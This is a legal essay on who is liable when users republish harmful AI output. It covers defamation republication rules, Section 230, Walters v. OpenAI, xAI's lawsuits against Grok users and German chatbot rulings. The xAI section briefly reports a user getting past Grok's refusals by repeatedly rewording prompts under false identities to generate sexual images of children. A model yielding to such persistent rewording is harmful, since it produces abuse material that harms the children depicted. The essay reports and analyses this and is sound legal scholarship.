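# Who Is Responsible When Users Spread Harmful AI Output

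## How one AI answer becomes a widespread harm, and what republication law says

Generative AI models produce text and images for one person at a time, so a false or harmful answer often does little damage until somebody shares it. A user posts a screenshot, other people share it, and a social network's recommendation software shows it to strangers. Who should be responsible for the resulting harm is an open question in law and AI governance. The four main candidates are the developer, which trains the model and often also runs the service through which people use it; the deployer, a company that offers its own or someone else's model inside a product; the user who shares the output; and the platform, such as a social network, where the user posts it.

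Defamation law, which protects reputation against false statements, has long dealt with the same pattern. One person makes a false claim, others repeat it, and a court has to decide how much of the damage each person is responsible for. Lawyers call the repetition "republication".

### The Dana Reyes example

Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot about a builder, Dana Reyes, and the chatbot falsely states that a court convicted Reyes of fraud. The homeowner posts a screenshot on a social network, and 40 people see it on day one. On day two, Reyes learns of the post and writes to the chatbot's developer. On day three, an account with a large following reposts the screenshot, and by day seven the claim has 300,000 views.

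| Time | Event | What each actor controls |
|---|---|---|
| Before day one | The developer releases the model | Developer: training, testing, rules for questions about named people. Deployer, if there is one: instructions to the model, sources it can search, warnings on the screen |
| Day one | The homeowner reads the answer | Developer and deployer: any filter that checks answers before they appear. User: the question, and whether to look for a court record |
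| Day one | The homeowner posts the screenshot; 40 people see it | User: whether to post, and with what caption. Platform: its rules and its ranking of posts |
| Day two | Reyes writes to the developer | Developer: whether the chatbot gives the same answer again |
| Day three | The large account reposts | Account holder: whether to repost. Platform: ranking, labels, removal |
| Day seven | The claim has 300,000 views | Platform: removal. Both posters: deletion or a correction |

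In the simplest version of the case, the developer runs the chatbot itself. If a home-repair website had built the model into its search box, the website would be a deployer and would make some of the day-one choices instead of the developer.

The developer has most of the control before the answer appears, and the platform has most of it once the screenshot is on the network. Nearly all the views come after Reyes's letter, but the letter went to the developer, which can change the chatbot's answers and cannot take the screenshot down. View counts also measure the damage only roughly, because a bank manager or prospective customer who believes the claim may do Reyes more harm than 100,000 strangers in other cities would.

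### What Reyes would have to prove

American defamation law is mostly state law that judges have developed case by case. Courts often consult the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement is not itself law, but many state courts have adopted parts of it. Section 558 lists the elements of a defamation claim, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine stated them as Maine law in *Carey v. Mt. Desert Island Hosp.* (1995). A claimant must show (a) a false and defamatory statement about someone else, (b) an unprivileged publication of it to a third party, (c) fault amounting at least to negligence, and (d) "special harm", which roughly means financial loss, unless the statement is of a kind for which the law doesn't require such proof.

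Element (a) looks easy for Reyes to prove. Under section 559, a statement is defamatory if it tends to lower a person in the community's estimation or to put others off dealing with them, and an invented fraud conviction does both to a builder. In *Large Libel Models?*, the law professor Eugene Volokh rejects the possible defence that everyone knows chatbots make things up, because newspaper readers also know that papers sometimes get things wrong and may still take a given story as fact. A disclaimer does not defeat the claim if a reasonable reader would still take the answer as factual. John Goldberg, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal that discusses legal scholarship, mostly agrees but expects a prominent disclaimer to make judges, and some juries, more sceptical that the answer caused any harm.

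"Publication" is the legal term that departs furthest from its ordinary meaning. Section 577 defines it as communication, intentional or negligent, to someone other than the person defamed. Volokh gives examples in *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy: personal letters, telephone calls, and notes on a former employee's job record. A chatbot's reply to one user also fits the definition. The tort against Reyes (a tort is a civil wrong for which a court can award damages) can therefore be complete on day one, before anyone posts anything. If Reyes had been the only person to see the answer, there would have been no publication, because a statement seen only by its subject cannot hurt the subject's reputation.

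The negligence in section 577 concerns the act of communicating. Someone who leaves a libellous note where a visitor can read it has published it, but there is no publication if a stranger unexpectedly finds the note in the writer's desk. Element (c) separately concerns the truth of the statement.

Under (c), private individuals usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the speaker failed to take reasonable care over whether the statement was true. Public officials and public figures have to prove "actual malice", a standard the Supreme Court introduced in *New York Times v. Sullivan*. It means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it doesn't require spite. Reyes, an ordinary builder, would presumably have to prove only negligence.

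A claimant suing over a chatbot's statement has to show that the people who built or ran the chatbot were at fault. Goldberg reports Volokh's view that a company's general awareness that its model sometimes produces falsehoods would probably not amount to actual malice about any particular one. Negligence is easier to argue because a claimant can point to a careless design.

Element (d) depends partly on the fault standard. In *Possible Damages in Lawsuits Against AI Companies for Defamatory Communications*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh notes that a written libel is actionable in most states without proof of financial loss. But under the First Amendment, a private person who sues over a matter of public concern and proves only negligence must show damage to reputation and a resulting financial loss or emotional distress. So what a builder accused of fraud must prove could depend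 on whether a court treats the supposed fraud as a public or private concern. The rule may also change. A preliminary draft of the third Restatement, from March 2023, would give claimants without specific evidence of reputational harm only nominal damages.

Proof of damage is probably the weak point of most claims about chatbot answers. Goldberg imagines someone who learns from a friend that a certain question produces a defamatory answer but has no idea who else has seen it. That person would struggle to prove that the answer caused any harm. Volokh is more hopeful, since a subpoena for the company's logs might identify other users who asked the same thing. Reyes's position is unusual because the reposts that cause most of the damage also provide evidence of it.

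### Liability for repeating, and for being repeated

Republication law covers both the person who first makes a statement (section 576 of the Restatement) and the person who repeats it (section 578). A court can hold both liable for the same spread.

Under section 578, anyone who repeats a defamatory statement is "subject to liability as if he had originally published it". *The Law and Economics of Online Republication* (Perry, 2021) shows from a long run of cases that naming the source is no defence. Courts have traditionally justified this rule by saying that "talebearers are as bad as talemakers", and a repetition can reach more people than the original did. Under the common law, a caption reading "according to the chatbot" would therefore protect neither the homeowner nor the large account. Reyes would still have to prove fault against each of them separately.

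The common law has exceptions, and most of them suit the press. A fair and accurate report of an official proceeding is privileged. Some states also protect neutral reports of serious charges that a responsible organisation makes against a public figure, though many have refused to. Under the "wire service defence", a newspaper can reprint a story from a recognised news agency if nothing in it looks wrong and the paper neither knows it is false nor changes it substantially. A homeowner quoting a chatbot would have trouble using any of these exceptions.

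Section 576 is the most important rule for developers. Under clause (c), the first speaker's publication is a legal cause of harm from repetition if "the repetition was reasonably to be expected". According to the Restatement's commentary, courts should take into account "the known tendency of human beings to repeat discreditable statements" and may consider whether the speaker gave any sign that the information should go no further. Volokh describes liability for foreseeable repetition as the majority view among the states, though some appear to reject it. English law is similar. Swan Turton's *The Victoria Beckham Slander Case* reports that the Court of Appeal, in a slander case against Beckham, quoted a leading textbook that lists three situations in which a speaker is liable for repetition: the speaker authorised or intended it, the listener had a duty to repeat the statement, or repetition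 was its natural and probable result.

In *Chandler v. Berlin* (2021), an opinion by Judge Pillard, the federal appeals court in Washington considered how much a speaker has to foresee. In 2003 a private investigator, Donald Berlin, sold a client a report alleging that the businessman Christopher Chandler and his brother laundered money for Russian officials and organised crime. Every page was marked "confidential". Chandler alleged that the client gave the report to a British newspaper in 2017, and he sued Berlin for the original sale and for the leak.

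The court let the claim over the sale go forward because a jury might find that Chandler had sued in time, but it rejected the claim over the leak. Pillard wrote that a claimant does not have to show that the speaker could foresee the exact repetition or its date, but the speaker must have had reason to expect repetition in circumstances "at least roughly similar" to the real ones. A confidential report that surfaces in the press 14 years later does not meet that test. A source who talks to a reporter meets it most clearly, since the source knows the reporter may publish what they say. A long delay does not by itself defeat a claim. Pillard discussed *Green v. Cosby*, in which a Massachusetts federal court refused to dismiss a claim over the 2014 republication of a 2005 statement, because the plaintiffs alleged that Bill Cosby's representative had meant it for reuse whenever the accusations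 came up again.

The chatbot's answer to the homeowner falls between the confidential report and the remark to a reporter. It went privately to one person, who was not a journalist, but it carried no request for confidence, and the screenshot appeared the same day. A Canadian decision that Perry describes, *Pritchard v. Van Nes*, comes closer to the way the claim about Reyes spread. The British Columbia Supreme Court held a woman liable for the wider circulation of her defamatory Facebook posts, reasoning that anyone who posts there must expect some dissemination. The decision bears more directly on the homeowner than on the developer in Reyes's case, because the developer had not put the words on a network designed for sharing.

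*Chandler* also left open whether foreseeable repetition gives the claimant a separate claim against the first speaker for each repetition, or only larger damages on the original claim. The answer could decide a case where the deadline for suing over the original statement has passed but the repetition is recent.

### How many claims 300,000 views make

If every reader counted as a new publication, Reyes would have 300,000 claims. English law once took almost that position. In *Duke of Brunswick v. Harmer* (1849), a newspaper sold one copy of an issue more than 17 years old, and the court treated the sale as a fresh libel even though the only new reader was the Duke's own agent. American courts at first followed the general rule, but in the age of mass media they replaced it with the single publication rule, now section 577A(3) of the Restatement. Under that rule, one edition of a book or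 newspaper, or one broadcast, is one publication and gives rise to one claim.

The time limit for suing runs from the first release and is often as short as a year, according to *The Single Publication Rule and Online Copyright*, a 2010 note in the *Harvard Law Review*. A new edition, a substantial change to the content or a deliberate attempt to reach a new audience restarts the time limit. New York's highest court extended this single publication rule to websites in *Firth v. State* (2002), reasoning that otherwise each visit to a page would restart the limit, potentially for ever. Courts elsewhere have followed the decision.

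The single publication rule limits the number of lawsuits but not the damages, since the claimant can recover for the whole audience in one action. In Reyes's case, the homeowner's post is one publication however many people see it, and the large account's repost is another because a different person made it. The chatbot's answers are harder to classify because the rule covers only mass communications, and section 577A otherwise treats each communication to a different person as separate. If the chatbot gave the same false answer to five more homeowners, the developer would probably have published it five more times.

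### Distributors and Section 230

The common law has a lighter rule for those who only pass material along. Under section 581, someone who "only delivers or transmits" another person's defamatory matter is liable only if they know, or have reason to know, of its defamatory character. "Reason to know" means having information from which a reasonably intelligent person would infer that the matter is defamatory. The rule covers bookshops, newsstands and libraries, but not newspapers and broadcasters, because they choose and edit what they carry. Telephone companies, which merely transmit, are not liable at all.

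Online services did not fit these categories well. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe as the distributor of a newsletter it carried without reviewing, and CompuServe escaped liability. Four years later a New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated its bulletin boards. As Perry explains, the two rulings gave online services a reason not to moderate.

Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code. It bars courts from treating any "provider or user" of an interactive computer service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from a different "information content provider". An information content provider is anyone who is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information. The section also blocks state-law claims that are inconsistent with it,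 which can include defamation claims. It does not protect against claims under federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law, or against certain sex-trafficking claims. A separate provision shields services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

The words "or user" in Section 230 can protect people who repost what others wrote. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal*, the California Supreme Court applied the section to a woman who had posted on two newsgroups an article that someone else had emailed to her. It also held that the distributor rule does not apply online, so having notice of a falsehood does not make someone liable for passing it on. The court concluded that the victim of an online republication "may only seek recovery from the original source of the statement".

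Online, Section 230 displaces much of sections 578 and 581 but leaves section 576 in place. The statute does not prevent liability for information that a company has itself developed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024). It is therefore an important and disputed question whether a chatbot's answer is the developer's own information or someone else's.

### Harms that need an audience

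A person's reputation is harmed only when other people think less of them. One reader is enough to cause that harm, and more readers usually increase it. Courts developed the republication rules for this kind of harm, and those rules are direct precedent for Reyes.

The torts of "false light" (portraying someone to the public in a false and highly offensive way) and disclosure of private facts depend even more on an audience. Both require publicity, which means communication to the public at large or to so many people that the matter is substantially certain to become public knowledge. The chatbot's single reply to the homeowner would not meet that test, though Volokh argues that similar answers to many users over time could.

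Other harms can occur without the output spreading. If a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose of a medicine and the patient takes it, the harm is done even if nobody else sees the answer. A sexual image of a real person, made without consent, arguably wrongs that person as soon as the model produces it, and circulating it harms them further. Some falsehoods cause harm only when they reach an audience but damage nobody's reputation, such as an invented report that a bridge has collapsed.

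In all of these cases, republication law is at most an analogy. The question in section 576, whether the first speaker had reason to expect what others would do, also makes sense for the bridge report, but no one could bring a defamation claim over it. The wrong dose involves no repetition to foresee, and a court would turn to ordinary negligence or product liability.

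## The view that whoever spreads the output answers for it

One way to divide responsibility is to hold each person responsible only for what they said or posted. The developer would then answer at most for the chatbot's reply to the homeowner, and everyone who posted the screenshot would answer for their own post. Most US states also hold a first speaker liable for repetition they could foresee. New York's highest court has refused to do so for more than a century, and its reasons are the best legal argument for placing responsibility on users.

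### New York's rule

The complaint in *Schoepflin v. Coffey* (1900) alleged that Michael Coffey said in Albany, in front of two newsmen, that a grand jury had indicted Charles Schoepflin, a state legislator, in connection with a bill before the assembly. One of the newsmen managed the city's Associated Press office, and papers around the state printed the claim. Schoepflin sued Coffey for libel over the printed stories and won at trial.

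The Court of Appeals reversed. Judge Martin wrote that the first speaker is not liable for "voluntary and unjustifiable repetition" by people he did not ask and does not control, who "thereby make themselves liable" to the victim. Coffey knew he was talking to a reporter, but nobody had mentioned publication. Schoepflin needed evidence that Coffey had asked for the story or done something to bring it about, and a suspicion that Coffey thought his words might be printed was not enough. Judge Vann disagreed on this point. Coffey had known the reporter for years and had talked to him only as a collector of news, so Vann would have let a jury decide whether Coffey meant the papers to print the story.

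This view rests partly on causation. Martin defined the legal cause of an injury as whatever produces it in a continuous sequence, with no new cause interrupting it. On that definition, a newspaper's decision to print a rumour is a new cause, which lawyers call an intervening act, because the editor is free to leave the rumour out.

The court also thought the victim already had somebody to sue, since everyone who repeats a slander is liable for the damage the repetition does. That idea was old by 1900. In *Terwilliger v. Wands* (1858), Judge Strong had treated a person who repeats a slander as liable "in like manner as if he alone had uttered" it. In *Hastings v. Stetson* (1879), Chief Justice Gray of Massachusetts stated his state's version of the rule in almost the same words that the New York court later used.

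New York's highest court applied the rule again in 2010. Ronald Geraci was a commissioner of a Long Island fire district and had once been Thomas Probst's partner in a business selling fire trucks. In 2002 Probst falsely wrote to the district's board that Geraci had shared in the commission on a vehicle the district bought. More than three years later *Newsday* reported the allegation, and the trial judge let the jury see the article. The jury awarded $2.95 million, which the judge cut to $800,000. In *Ronald Geraci v. Thomas Probst*, Chief Judge Lippman threw out the award and ordered a new trial on damages because Probst had nothing to do with the article.

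Lippman worried that a jury that sees the newspaper's story might blame the first speaker for a separate libel that someone else committed. He also thought that Geraci would have lost this point under the Restatement's foreseeability test, because Probst had not talked to *Newsday* or spread the claim widely.

Judge Smith dissented alone, arguing that the rule was no longer justified. In 1900, someone defamed by a newspaper had a reasonable chance of winning damages from it. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a public official has had to prove actual malice. Smith saw no realistic hope that Geraci could prove it against *Newsday*, so if Probst did not pay for the harm the article did, nobody would. The majority did not answer this point directly, and New York courts have still kept the rule. The New York Appellate Digest (2015) reports a case in which an appeals court ordered a new trial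 on damages because nothing showed that the defendants were responsible for other people's repetition of a slander.

### Why a chatbot's developer might deserve the rule more than Coffey did

Coffey was talking to a reporter, whereas a chatbot usually answers someone with no connection to the press, in a private conversation. The developer has no part in what happens next. The user chooses the question, can look for a court record, decides whether to post and writes the caption.

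Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a law firm's guide to the early cases, suggests that fault may be easier to prove against people who republish AI falsehoods, because there will be a record of what they asked, what they received and what they did with it. If the homeowner had asked the chatbot whether it was sure, seen it retract its answer and posted the original anyway, the chat log would be strong evidence of actual malice.

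A user can contribute to an answer's content through prompts, as well as to its spread. Someone who asks for a news story saying that Dana Reyes was convicted of fraud has supplied the falsehood, and the model only writes it up. In Reyes's case, though, the homeowner asked an honest question about a builder, and the false conviction came from the model. So the main reason to hold the homeowner responsible is the decision to post, and the prompt adds little.

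### Walters v. OpenAI, where the user stopped the falsehood

The best-known American ruling on a chatbot's defamatory answer involves a user who acted as this view expects. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist and board member of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit the foundation had filed. According to the judgment, as quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank, ChatGPT warned him that it could not open the link he had supplied and had no information from the period when the complaint was filed.

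After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary anyway. The summary, quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024), described a complaint against the radio host Mark Walters, "who is accused of defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. Walters had no part in the lawsuit. When Riehl asked more questions, ChatGPT invented more details. Riehl had a copy of the real complaint and concluded within about 90 minutes that the answer was false. He did not publish it, according to the case commentary *Walters v. OpenAI*.

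Walters sued OpenAI in apparently the first lawsuit to allege that a chatbot had produced defamatory content, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court, a Georgia trial court, granted OpenAI summary judgment, so it won without a trial. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the order on each of its grounds in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

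Cason held that the answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as stating "actual facts" without trying to verify it. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, and he had seen repeated warnings about this.

Walters also failed to prove fault. To show negligence, he needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and that OpenAI had done less, and he offered neither. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a model it knew would sometimes invent things. Cason replied that this would be strict liability, because OpenAI would have to pay for every error no matter how careful it was. Walters also needed to prove actual malice because he was a public figure, whose show by his own account drew an audience of 1.2 million per quarter-hour segment. OpenAI's expert testified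 that its efforts to reduce errors led the industry, and Walters did not rebut this.

The claim failed on damages as well. Walters conceded at his deposition that he had suffered no actual harm. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, and he could not get presumed damages, which don't require proof of loss, without showing actual malice.

Goldman thinks the case was so weak that it offers only limited guidance, and that seems right. Cason never had to consider a user who repeats the output, because Riehl did not repeat any of it. The ruling gives only indirect support to the view that users are responsible, because Cason expected a warned and experienced reader to check the output.

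If Riehl had believed the answer and put it in an article, the ruling on damages would no longer fit, since Walters could point to readers and perhaps to lost work. The ruling on meaning would also be doubtful, because it depended on Riehl's experience, the warnings and the complaint in his possession, none of which his readers would have had. People who see a screenshot are in a similar position, because it usually leaves out the terms of use and anything the chatbot said earlier. Only the ruling on fault would largely stand, though a better-prepared claimant could bring an expert to say what a careful developer does. A court would then have to decide whether OpenAI or Riehl should pay for the harm done by the article, a question Cason avoided.

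Nataly Tedone, a solicitor's associate writing for the media-law blog Inforrm (2026), expects that as people come to rely on chatbots at work, courts will find it harder to assume that users disbelieve them. This complicates the view that users are responsible for what they spread, because repeating a chatbot's claim is less careless when it is more reasonable to trust the chatbot. As models improve, users would therefore become less blameworthy for the errors that remain.

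### xAI's suits against its own users

Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot and image generator Grok, has gone further than other developers in trying to put responsibility on users. On 14 July 2026 it sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The Reuters report *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (Brittain, 2026) describes the case as one of the first an AI company has brought against a user for allegedly generating explicit material.

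The complaint alleges that Harwood uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children and tried to make Grok turn them into sexual images. According to xAI's account, quoted in The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026), he opened several accounts under false identities, wrote misleading prompts, and kept altering them to get around Grok's refusals. xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026). The theory is that a user who works to defeat a safeguard takes on responsibility for any output that results.

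xAI also gave figures for its enforcement. In 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, and it credited the reports with at least 244 arrests. That is one arrest for about every 300 reports, though one suspect may account for several reports and investigations take time. The figures come from xAI's own court filing. They don't separate requests that Grok refused from images that it made, so they say more about how often xAI acts against users than about how well its safeguards work.

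By late August xAI had also sued a photographer in Bentonville, Arkansas. He is accused of using Grok to make sexual images from photographs of young clients, and the OECD's *Photographer Charged for Using Grok AI to Generate Child Abuse Material* (2026) reports more than 200 charges against him. xAI says he bears full legal responsibility for the images, according to gen-ai.news' *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026). In July the Potts Law Firm (2026) had sued xAI itself on behalf of one child's family.

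If xAI's allegations are true, few people would deny that these users deserve most of the blame. They wanted the harmful output, knew what it was and, in Harwood's case, hid who they were. But their guilt may not clear the developer. The Next Web points out that, by xAI's own account, Harwood kept rephrasing until something worked. If a persistent amateur can get past a safeguard that way, the developer could have expected someone to try.

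The legal claim is also narrower than the rhetoric around it. xAI is suing for breach of its terms of service, which include an indemnity, a promise by the user to cover xAI's losses and legal costs. PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026) reports that xAI wants Harwood to pay its reasonable expenses if his victims sue it. But the victims never agreed to those terms, so the indemnity can't stop them from suing xAI. It only lets xAI recover its costs from the user afterwards, if the user has the money.

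Mike Masnick has long argued that users, rather than platforms, should be liable for their own violations. But his Techdirt article, *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), objects to the suit, partly because the terms are so broad. The indemnity covers claims "in any way related to" a person's use of the service or its outputs, and that wording doesn't limit it to criminals or people who defeat safeguards.

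### When the user is a poor defendant

Riehl was unusually well placed to check ChatGPT's answer. The homeowner might have to search the records of several courts, and finding nothing would not prove that Reyes had no conviction. A defender of the user view can reply that the homeowner only needed to refrain from announcing a crime based only on a chatbot's answer, not to establish the truth. That reply is fair for an accusation against a named person, but weaker for a warning about a collapsed bridge, where waiting for confirmation carries its own risk.

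Anonymity is more a practical problem for this view than an objection to its principle. Developers and platforms keep account records that courts can order them to hand over. But a builder whose reputation has been damaged has far fewer resources to investigate than the police do, and the most harmful account may belong to someone in another country.

Many users couldn't pay for the damage even if a court held them liable. Defenders of this view usually reply that tort law often leaves victims of insolvent wrongdoers without compensation, and that a defendant's poverty is no reason to make a bystander pay. They assume that the developer is a bystander, which is the point in dispute.

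There is also an economic argument for making one person pay. Perry argues that when several people share the damages for a harm, each has less reason to take care. Suppose a false claim would do $10,000 of damage and a $3,000 check would prevent it. A person liable for the full amount would pay for the check, but one of five people splitting the damages equally would expect to owe only $2,000 and might not bother. Perry's model of reposting is more complicated because each repost adds its own harm, but it raises the same worry.

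Perry would hold the originator liable, though. When a model gives a false answer to an honest question, the obvious originator is the company that built and runs it. The argument supports user liability only where the user's prompt or caption supplied the falsehood. Perry would also make exceptions for originators who cannot be identified or cannot pay, and a rule that singled out users would need similar exceptions far more often.

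### Could the person who posts a chatbot's words be immune?

Section 230 is the biggest obstacle in the United States to holding users responsible for the AI output they spread. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal*, it protected a woman who reposted someone else's article. Whether it also protects someone who posts a chatbot's answer depends on who counts as having created or developed the answer.

If courts treat the developer as the sole creator of the answer, the homeowner resembles Rosenthal and may well be immune. If they decide that the homeowner created it by prompting, the homeowner loses the immunity and the developer can argue for it. If they find that both helped create it, Section 230 would protect neither. Quinn Emanuel describes the statute's application to AI output as unsettled. An honest question seems a weak reason to call the homeowner a co-author of a fictitious conviction, but someone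 who asked for the false story would have trouble presenting it as another's work.

A chatbot also may not "provide" its answers in the relevant sense. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a federal appeals court limited the immunity to material that a reasonable recipient would think the sender had supplied for publication online. A reply in a private chat may not qualify, though the case for it is stronger if the chatbot has a button for sharing conversations.

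Immunity for users would undermine New York's rule too. Martin excused the first speaker partly because people who repeat a falsehood are themselves liable. If Section 230 protects the people who repost and New York's rule protects the developer, nobody is liable for the harm the reposts cause. Smith made the same objection in the Geraci case, but it is stronger here. The actual-malice standard made it hard for public figures to sue newspapers, while Section 230 would also stop private people from suing, even over reposts by someone who knew the claim was false.

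Defenders of the user view can answer that the fault lies with the statute, which Congress could change. Perry reports that other Western countries, unlike the United States, hold people liable for reposting, usually if they endorsed the material, knowingly widened its audience or repeated it. Even under American law, the immunity does not cover what posters write themselves. Perry would hold a person liable for adding substantial unlawful content to a repost, since this amounts to a new publication.

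### What Reyes could recover

Under New York's rule, the developer would answer only for its chatbot's reply to the homeowner. That reply could still have caused Reyes a real loss if the homeowner had been about to hire Reyes and chose another builder, though Reyes would have to prove that the developer was at fault. The homeowner would answer for the original post but not for the repost on day three, because the rule also protects the homeowner from liability for what other people repeat.

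The owner of the large account would therefore owe most of the damages, despite possibly never having used the chatbot. The owner saw only a screenshot, without whatever warnings the homeowner saw. But reposting a criminal accusation against a private person to a large following, with no court record to support it, looks careless. If the owner is identifiable and has money, he or she is probably the best defendant Reyes could sue under the user view.

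In an American court, Section 230 might well defeat that claim. Reyes's chances would then depend on what the posters had added. Someone who posted only a screenshot might be immune, but a caption saying "this man stole from his customers" would be the poster's own statement.

If Reyes sued the developer and the chatbot's terms contained an indemnity as broad as xAI's, the developer could also ask the homeowner to cover its legal costs. A clause worded like xAI's would apply even though the homeowner had asked an honest question and believed the answer.

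## The view that developers answer for repetition they could foresee

Most American states appear to reject New York's rule and hold a first speaker liable for repetition the speaker had reason to expect. One can apply their rule to chatbots by arguing that the chatbot's answer is the developer's own statement, that the developer had reason to expect someone to repeat it, and that the repetition did damage the answer alone would not have done. The developer would then be liable for that damage, along with whoever repeated the answer.

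The argument assumes that the developer was at fault for the false answer. A developer that had taken reasonable care would owe Reyes nothing, however far the screenshot travelled. Under this view, the homeowner and the owner of the large account also remain liable for their own posts, whereas Perry would generally make only the originator pay.

### Whose statement is a chatbot's answer?

American courts have said little about whether a chatbot's answer should be attributed to the company behind it, and Section 230 complicates the question. German courts have gone further in addressing it.

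On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I granted two publishing companies a preliminary injunction against Google over AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows with its search results. According to an account of the written judgment in PPC Land, a news site about online marketing, a search that combined a publisher's name with the German word for a scam produced an answer that began with "Yes" and called the company known for dubious business practices. The overviews also connected the publishers to companies that ran subscription traps. None of the pages Google cited made that connection, and the article it cited first did not mention the publishers.

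For two decades German courts had held search engines liable only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to give AI Overviews the same protection because it considered them Google's own content. Google's system had used its own words and arranged the material under its own headings. The court gave most weight to the fact that the overviews made claims found in none of the sources. It added that protecting Google might leave the publishers without a remedy, because they could not sue the source websites for claims those sites never made.

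Reyes is in much the same position, since no website had reported a fraud conviction before the chatbot invented one. A chatbot that accurately summarised a libellous newspaper article would be a harder case, because the victim could sue the newspaper.

Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI answers blindly and can check the links. The Munich court replied that casual readers may take a self-contained statement at face value, and that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Judge Cason reasoned differently in *Walters*, but that case involved an experienced user who had seen repeated warnings. The Munich court noted that nothing in the overview suggested it might be unreliable.

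The ruling is provisional, and Google said it disagreed and planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). The court did not decide whether a company must check an AI answer only after someone complains, because the publishers had already complained.

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a post on an Oxford law faculty blog, Giovanni Vetrugno sees other German courts moving in the same direction. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court applied personality rights, which protect reputation among other things, to a falsehood that Grok had invented. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled on a chatbot that had wrongly described two doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine or plastic surgery.

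The Hamm chatbot ran on the website of the doctors' company. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court held that the doctors, as managing directors, were responsible for the chatbot's claims regardless of what data had gone into it. The court also rejected their argument that the chatbot was a third party. Because the doctors were deployers, the ruling suggests that a company may have to treat a chatbot's statements as its own even if it didn't train the model. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

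None of the three rulings, as these accounts describe them, holds a company liable for repetition by users. The Munich court discussed a "risk of repetition", but it meant the risk that Google's own system would make the claims again. The Hamm case was about consumers who might read the chatbot's claims on the company's site. Both courts issued injunctions, so neither had to decide who should pay for harm that spread further. The rulings support the claim that an AI system's answer counts as the company's own, but they do not address the rest of the argument.

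A California law from 2025, AB 316, has a similarly limited effect. DLA Piper explains that a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. In California, the developer could still argue that the homeowner was at fault for what happened to Reyes, but it could not blame its model.

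### When a speaker has reason to expect repetition

Courts consider two factors from comment d to section 576(c): people's habit of repeating discreditable claims, and any sign that the information should not be passed on.

On The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh applies section 576(c) to AI companies. He accepts that one answer to one user will usually do limited damage, perhaps too little to justify a lawsuit, but thinks foreseeable repetition could make the company liable for more. He supports the rule with cases from Iowa, California and Washington, D.C.

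The Iowa case began in 1966, when a bank in Mason City was investigating missing cash. The bank's president told the local newspaper that some employees were off work because the company that insured the bank against staff dishonesty had stopped covering them. The newspaper named nobody, but Wanda Brown, an assistant cashier who had just lost her cover, sued the bank and won. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Brown v. First National Bank of Mason City* (1972).

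The bank argued that it was not responsible for what townspeople told one another after reading the paper. The court disagreed, reasoning that anyone who gives libellous material to a newspaper should expect others to repeat it. The court limited recovery to harm that was a "natural and probable consequence" of the libel or its repetition.

In *Schneider v. United Airlines, Inc.* (1989), the California Court of Appeal dealt with a credit record. In 1980 United Airlines and a co-defendant told the credit agency TRW that they had "charged off" $200 on Eugene and Bernice Schneider's account, or written it off as a bad debt. A bank that had received information from TRW refused the Schneiders credit cards. The next year TRW sent its report to a second bank, which refused them a cheque guarantee card.

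The Schneiders sued over the second report, and the trial court thought they were too late because they had known about the charge-off for more than a year. The appeal court held that each repetition gave them a new claim with its own deadline. They could sue the companies that had supplied the information, because passing on such information is a credit agency's job. The court in *Schneider* therefore answered for California a question that Pillard left open in *Chandler*. It ruled only on the deadline, though, and did not decide whether the credit entry was libellous.

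The third case, *Oparaugo v. Watts* (2005), offers less guidance. Cletus Oparaugo alleged that his estranged wife had written a letter, addressed "To Whom It May Concern", falsely claiming that he had been arrested about five times for drug possession. The letter reached officials in Nigeria, and a court there eventually showed it to him. The D.C. Court of Appeals stated the foreseeability rule in one sentence, but held that showing the letter to Oparaugo himself was not publication. It let his lawsuit continue for other reasons.

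*Brown* and *Schneider* support Reyes's claim against the developer less strongly than the general wording of the rule suggests, because newspapers and credit agencies are in the business of passing information on and the homeowner is not. In an older California case, the recipient had less obvious reason to repeat what she had received. An apartment manager gave an airline's chief stewardess a letter accusing two tenants of noisy, drunken parties, and a copy went up on the airline's bulletin board. The airline employed one of the tenants and had recently dismissed the other.

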